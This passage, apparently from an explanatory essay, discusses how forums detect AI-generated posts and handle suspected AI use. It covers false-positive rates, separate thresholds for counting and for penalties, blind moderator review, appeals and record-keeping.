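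The main argument against penalties is that the accusation often can't be verified. Philippe wrote that when people appealed other kinds of suspension, staff could nearly always confirm the moderator's reasons, but with AI use they often couldn't. An innocent person may also have no way to prove that they didn't use AI. He suspected that false accusations were driving contributors away, since the number of people who posted at least three answers a week had fallen by 42% since ChatGPT's release. But ChatGPT may have caused much of that fall by giving people less reason to visit the site.

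Supporters of enforcement can reply that moderators also rely on patterns to remove spam, and that detectors have improved greatly since 2023. The low false-positive rates measured for commercial detectors make the EA Forum's labels much easier to defend than a label based on Stack Exchange's 2023 tests would have been. But those rates don't justify banning someone on a score alone, because the false-positive rate could be much higher for people with a similar writing style.

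### Thresholds, review and appeals

An operator can choose an acceptable false-positive rate for each response and set the thresholds accordingly. A forum with 10,000 human posts a month might accept 1% for its private moderation queue and 0.1% for public labels. Moderators would read about 100 human posts a month unnecessarily, and about ten writers would get a false label. For suspensions, the forum might set a limit of 0.01% and still require other evidence. To support a limit that low, it would need to test the detector on at least 30,000 old posts and get no false flags.

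Estimating how many posts are AI-generated requires a looser threshold than punishing members does. A very strict threshold misses so much AI text that the estimate depends heavily on the threshold's assumed sensitivity. Suppose 10% of posts are AI-generated, and the operator believes a strict threshold catches 40% of them when it catches only 30%. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the corrected estimate is 7.5%. If a looser threshold has a false-positive rate of 5% and the operator believes it catches 90% of AI posts when it catches 80%, the corrected estimate is 8.8%. The operator should keep the two thresholds separate so that nobody uses a flag from the counting system against a member.

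Before imposing a serious penalty, a moderator should read several of the person's posts, mixed with posts by other people, without seeing the detector's scores. Otherwise the moderator may simply accept the detector's result. The moderator can then check for evidence outside the text, such as leftover chatbot code or a sudden change in posting speed. Wikipedia similarly reserves speedy deletion for the most objective signs.

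Saved drafts could help wrongly flagged users. A long series of drafts in which sentences gradually appear and change is decent evidence that a person wrote the post, although a cheat could copy out a chatbot's answer by hand. The absence of drafts means little, as Philippe acknowledged, because many people write in another program first.

A different moderator should handle the appeal and accept earlier writing or notes as evidence, but not require them. Running the post through a second detector may add no new evidence. Chambers and Kelley found that another free detection tool gave the same scores as OpenAI's to two decimal places, so it was probably running the same model. A user who saw both tools flag a post could easily mistake this for independent confirmation.

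For each decision, the forum should save the text that the detector scored, the detector's version, the score and threshold, any rules that matched and the moderator's reason. Stack Exchange's interim policy requires moderators to be able to explain an action when staff ask, which is much easier with a record made at the time. The forum can keep some of its rules secret, but it should at least tell the user which posts it objected to and whether the evidence came from the wording, the formatting or the account's behaviour.

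Successful appeals can reveal mistakes, such as a site template that triggers the detector, but they are a poor measure of the error rate. Many people leave without appealing, and newcomers may not know they can. The operator can get a better measure by having moderators review a random sample of all flags, including undisputed ones.

The operator should repeat the tests on old posts and newly generated ones whenever the detector changes, a popular chatbot gets a new model or the site changes its formatting. For example, a new editor that converts straight quotation marks to curly ones could make thousands of human posts match a formatting rule. Until the tests are finished, the forum can suspend automatic labels and rejections and send new flags to moderators instead.
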